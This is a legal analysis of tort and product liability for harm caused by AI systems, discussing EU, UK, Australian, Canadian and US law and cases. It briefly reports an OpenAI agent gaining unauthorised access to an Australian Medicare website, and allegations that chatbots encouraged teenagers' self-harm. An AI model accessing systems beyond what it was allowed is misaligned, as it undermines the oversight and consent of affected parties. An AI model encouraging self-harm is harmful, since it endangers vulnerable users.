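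In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell voluntary cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly. In the same period Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A developer without cover may be unable to pay a large award of damages.

A fund would help in that situation, but no country appears to have set up an industry-financed pool for AI injuries of the kind Lea had in mind. The EU directive permits one but does not require it. Where victims of a defective product go uncompensated because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable firms are insolvent, a member state may use an existing compensation scheme for the sector or create a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenue". This would include the robot's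 victim whose claim failed because of the development risk defence. Some member states already have schemes that compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective, so there is a precedent for covering harm from non-defective products too.

### The effect on innovation

The main argument against strict liability is that it discourages useful work. Soyer and Tettenborn take this seriously even though they favour strict liability for injuries. A new technology has no claims history from which insurers could calculate premiums, so developers facing heavy liability might be unable to buy cover and might give up. Developers might also spend far more on precautions than the risk justifies.

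Politicians repeated a version of this argument in October 2026, when the European Parliament debated whether to revive the AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, replied that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Her point is that the accident costs the same whoever pays for it. Without liability, the victim bears that cost and the developer's product looks cheaper than it is. If the product is worth more than the harm it does, the developer should be able to pay for the harm and still make a profit.

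The reply is weaker where a developer creates benefits it cannot charge for, or where a single accident could bankrupt it. The directive partly addresses the worry about small firms by letting a manufacturer that uses a small company's software agree not to recover compensation from that company. The recitals also give a reason to expect liability to increase the use of AI, since customers would have the same protection as with other products and businesses would know their legal position. Neither side in the October debate could cite experience under the new rules. The Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits, and on the availability of product liability insurance, by 9 December 2030.

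### Certification

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the nearest equivalent to the certification that Lea wanted. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, a provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Many providers may do this themselves, but an outside body must assess some systems. Stanciuc reports that later amendments cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it. In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month. These commitments remain voluntary. The EU has also settled a question Lea left open, which is how certification should affect liability. A breach of a mandatory safety rule helps the claimant to prove a defect, but passing an assessment does not protect the manufacturer from liability unless the legal requirements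 themselves caused the defect. Scherer's scheme, by contrast, would have rewarded certified developers by making their victims prove negligence.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia has passed no comparable liability law for AI. In its response to a Senate committee on AI, the Australian Government (2026) said established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Then in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government in September, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a rapid review.

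On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations. The government accepted all of them but did not release the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and developing options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

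None of the measures reported so far would compensate an injured person. Fines go to the state, and a new criminal offence would not in itself give the victim a claim for damages. Someone injured by a robot in Canberra in December 2026 still has to rely on negligence or on the Australian Consumer Law, which allows a development risk defence. Mandatory reporting could help victims indirectly, because a developer will find it harder to call an accident unforeseeable once it or a competitor has reported a similar one.

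## Unforeseeable behaviour and shared blame in the common law since 2017

If Lea was right that unforeseeable behaviour defeats a negligence claim, a victim who has to rely on negligence will lose. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow, later a judge in San Francisco, had raised the same worry in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He argued that courts would struggle to identify a legally responsible cause when many interacting programs produced a loss that nobody had predicted. He proposed that developers submit programs to a "Turing registry" for certification. The registry would charge more for riskier programs and pay from a claims fund for the harm that certified programs caused, regardless of fault.

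The American writer Bathaee, whom the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) quotes at length, reasoned much as Lea did. An AI system may find patterns that no human can visualise, and Bathaee thought that if even its creator cannot foresee the result, a reasonable person cannot either. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 conference paper, still describes a "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on the reason the AI failed.

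Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, examined a related defence. American courts have sometimes treated an unforeseeable event between the defendant's conduct and the injury as a "superseding cause", which frees even a careless defendant from liability. A developer might argue that whatever the system learned after the sale was such an event. Kowert thought this unlikely to work as a complete defence, because courts were abandoning the doctrine as a separate defence and dividing liability according to fault instead. Even the older doctrine had an exception for cases in which the intervening event was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot avoid liability for a mauling by blaming the tiger.

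### The kind of harm and the way it happened

The main objection to Lea's argument is that courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamps were foreseeable.

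The High Court of Australia had taken a similar approach two years earlier in *Chapman v Hearse*. Chapman drove carelessly, crashed and was left lying in the road. A doctor stopped to help him, and another careless driver, Hearse, hit and killed the doctor. Chapman was liable because harm of the same general character was foreseeable, even if the precise sequence was not, and he had to contribute a quarter of the damages.

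If a court takes this approach to Lea's robot, the third step of his argument usually fails. The developer may have been unable to predict which combination of inputs would make the robot swing its arm, but anyone who builds a strong machine to move among people can foresee that it might hit one of them. Blue (2024), in *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, mentions a real accident of this type, in which a self-driving vehicle killed a woman walking a bicycle because it could recognise a pedestrian or a moving bicycle but not the combination. Few people would have predicted that particular fault, though the risk of a car hitting a pedestrian is well known.

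Courts can still describe the harm more narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a nearby worker. The English Court of Appeal rejected his claim because, although a splash was foreseeable, it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The British Columbia Law Institute cites a more recent Canadian case, *Rankin's Garage*, in which a garage stored a car unlocked with its keys in the ashtray. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owner could not reasonably have foreseen injury from a young thief's reckless driving.

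In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects the two sides in an AI case to disagree about how to describe the risk, with claimants using general terms and defendants pointing to the particular chain of events. Writing about personal injury in American law, he wants courts to accept broad categories of risk when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. They would then treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. So that developers would not be liable for everything, courts would examine the facts in detail when deciding whether there was a breach and whether it was legally connected to the injury.

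Lea thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by relying on a system's unpredictability, because they often choose a design that performs well over one that people can understand and control. This argument is persuasive when a more predictable design would have done the job. If no such design would have, the developer can be criticised only for selling the system at all, and courts are reluctant to call that careless.

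Abungu reports that the scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch also want liability to depend on the general risk or category of harm. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch criticises the common assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. But these arguments are mostly about what judges should do, and Abungu also cites researchers who think it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury from AI was unforeseeable.

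### The missing precaution

Even if the court accepts that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, the robot's victim must still prove that somebody failed to take a reasonable precaution. Kowert explains the American version of this test, Judge Learned Hand's formula. A defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size.

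Suppose a device that limits the force of the robot's arm costs $50, and without it there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of an injury costing $2 million. The expected harm is $100, so the developer was careless to leave the device out. The court should count the risks of all sudden movements together, because a force limiter works against every one of them, whatever the cause. If the device guarded only against one freak movement with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected harm would be 20 cents and leaving it out would be reasonable. The victim therefore has a better chance arguing that a general safeguard was missing than arguing about the line of code or the training example that produced the movement.

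If the robot had every safeguard that a careful developer would have fitted, the claim fails. Lea's conclusion is then correct, but because the developer was not careless rather than because the harm was unforeseeable. A defender of negligence law might reply that there is no liability gap, because nobody wronged the victim. That reply is less convincing when a firm has sold a machine knowing that it will injure some people despite reasonable care.

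The victim may also lose because the evidence is inaccessible or because several firms blame one another. In such cases, someone may have been careless, and changing the rules of proof could help.

### British Columbia's proposal to adapt negligence

The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, made two recommendations that bear directly on Lea's argument. A committee of lawyers, computer scientists, engineers and doctors drew them up, and either legislators or judges could adopt them.

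The committee agreed with Lea that the conventional test of foreseeability works badly for AI, because it depends on human experience of cause and effect. If courts applied that test, people injured by machines would have less protection than people injured by other people. The committee therefore recommended that courts treat AI's unpredictability itself as a known risk, even when nobody could have predicted the particular harm. Developers could then not argue that harmful surprises in general were unforeseeable, though they could still argue that they had not foreseen a specific event.

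To limit liability, the court would consider what people knew about the system at the relevant time, its intended use, and other known or predictable uses. One organisation suggested judging a system by what people knew when the harm occurred, to encourage continuous monitoring. The committee declined because it thought it unfair to blame designers for facts discovered only after release, but it wanted courts to treat monitoring as part of reasonable care.

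The other recommendation deals with proof. A court could infer that carelessness caused the harm if three conditions hold:

- the claimant has proved that the AI system's output caused the harm;
- the evidence as a whole shows neither reasonable care nor an explanation of the system's behaviour consistent with it; and
- the system's characteristics make it unreasonable to expect the claimant to identify who did what wrong.

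Any defendant found to have taken reasonable care would escape the inference.

An earlier draft would have required the firm that supplied the complete system to explain its behaviour or disclose enough information for others to explain it. Critics pointed out that if the firm had bought the AI component from another company, it might understand the component no better than the victim did. The final version moves the inference to the end of the trial, after the court has heard all the evidence.

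This would help the robot's victim considerably if the developers kept poor records or could not show what tests they had run. But the victim still recovers nothing if every firm proves it was careful. The committee accepted this result because it rejected strict liability. It argued, among other things, that firms liable regardless of their care would have less incentive to keep improving their standards. That argument seems weak, because a strictly liable firm still saves money by preventing accidents.

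### Foreseeability across the supply chain

In *Locating fault for AI harms*, the Australian scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor (2025) draw on system safety, a theory that explains accidents by the conditions in which people and machines operate. They think lawyers have been looking for fault in the wrong place, mostly by starting with an aberrant output and trying to trace it back to a technical error. The hazard might lie in what the system lets users do, where a business deploys it, or how that business organises its staff. Different firms can foresee and control different parts of these conditions, so what counts as reasonable care can differ between them.

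In the robot case, the manufacturer might have known that the robot sometimes moved suddenly, while the deployer knew that visitors walked through the room where it worked. The manufacturer could have limited the arm's force and warned its customers, and the deployer could have kept visitors out of reach. Neither had to predict the movement that hurt someone, and either might be liable for omitting its own precautions. This fills a gap in the sixth step of Lea's argument, where he assumed that nobody else was better placed to foresee the harm.

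In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser applies similar reasoning to companion chatbots. Nobody can predict each reply, but Fraser concludes that dependency, emotional abuse and encouragement to self-harm were foreseeable risks. Some providers marketed the chatbots to people with mental ill-health, made them available to children and offered personas such as a "possessive girlfriend". Computer scientists have also known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very simple conversational programs.

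The approach is less useful when the deployment was sensible and the danger came from the model itself. A claimant also has to gather evidence about several organisations, which may cost more than investigating one.

### The UK legal statement of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for unintended harm from AI under the private law of England and Wales. The taskforce expects existing law to be adequate for such cases. The statement does not bind courts, but one of the lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential.

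Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the passage closest to Lea's robot. In it, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The passage concerns whether the machine's own decision breaks the causal link between a person's carelessness and the injury. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the taskforce said in its January 2026 draft that courts would be slow to find such a break, because policy favours making some legal person answerable. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce compared the machine to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the link even when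 the child acts deliberately.

The exception preserves only a small part of Lea's gap. A robot that swings its arm has done something of a foreseeable kind, even if its makers did not expect that particular swing. The exception would matter more if a cleaning robot taught itself to unscrew a gas pipe. The exception's wording leaves some room for argument, because it refers to the kind of act, whereas *Hughes* was about the kind of harm. A court that followed the wording closely might excuse a developer whose robot caused a foreseeable kind of injury through an unforeseeable kind of act.

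The taskforce's treatment of breach leaves more of the gap open. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. The court would look at the system's training data and at how the developer tested its outputs. If both were adequate, an English victim would have to rely on a contract or on strict product liability. Product liability would normally cover Lea's robot because it is a physical object, but probably not an AI system supplied purely as software.

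Pinsent Masons reads the statement as meaning that greater autonomy makes a developer more likely to be liable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes, however, that the taskforce acknowledges courts may find it hard to impose liability on AI providers at the highest levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. Lea was most worried about the machines furthest from human control, so the taskforce's general confidence in existing law is weakest in the cases that best support his argument.

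Responsibility also depends on a firm's place in the supply chain. The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is more exposed to liability than the developer of the general-purpose foundation model it runs on, because the foundation model's developer may be unable to foresee a particular use. A firm that builds an application on someone else's model may therefore be in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", having to pay an injured person without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.

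Some deployers are liable even if they were careful. A hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so it may have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool, regardless of what it could have foreseen. It may then claim a contribution from the tool's developer.

The taskforce also expects courts to help claimants with proof. If a developer should have kept records and did not, a judge may treat the claimant's evidence generously. Experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to show what would have happened. Where several careless parties contributed to one injury, it may be enough to show that each made a material contribution. All of this helps to link carelessness to an injury, but the claimant must first prove the carelessness.

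### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest version of the superseding cause argument that Kowert described.

Defendants can still make Lea's argument under the law, which expressly allows them to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A developer cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen that kind of harm. Foreseeability is the argument that matters under ordinary negligence law, so the new rule probably changes the outcome of few cases.

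### How courts divide the blame

Courts often find several people at fault and give each a share, but Lea wrote as if the likely alternatives were one liable party or none. The injured person's own share of the fault is called contributory negligence, and it reduces the damages. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) recounts the taskforce's example of a motorist who follows an AI-planned route while knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

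The best-known American verdict of this type is *Benavides v Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal.

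The jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings, not for negligence. The verdict still bears on Lea's 2017 remark that the industry could keep liability with users only "within limits", because Tesla was held responsible for a third of the harm even though the driver admitted that he had not been watching the road. Inattention is a foreseeable response to a car that steers itself, so the case is much easier than one about unforeseeable machine behaviour.

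How much victims receive also depends on whether each defendant is liable for all of the compensation or only a share. Tesla was liable only for a share matching its percentage of fault. Under joint and several liability, which Kowert describes and some American states retain, a victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant at fault. New South Wales generally has the same rule for personal injury, so the victim of Lea's robot would need to prove carelessness against only one solvent firm there.

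The chatbot cases have so far produced more allegations than findings. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence and product liability. Abungu cites the decision as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. At that stage the judge had to assume the alleged facts were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company should have foreseen the death.

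In *Raine v OpenAI*, a California case, the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They say OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a duty to build in protection for vulnerable users. According to Mandagere, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had advised the teenager more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. The claimants can cite this repeated advice as evidence that the danger was foreseeable, and OpenAI can cite it as evidence that it took care.
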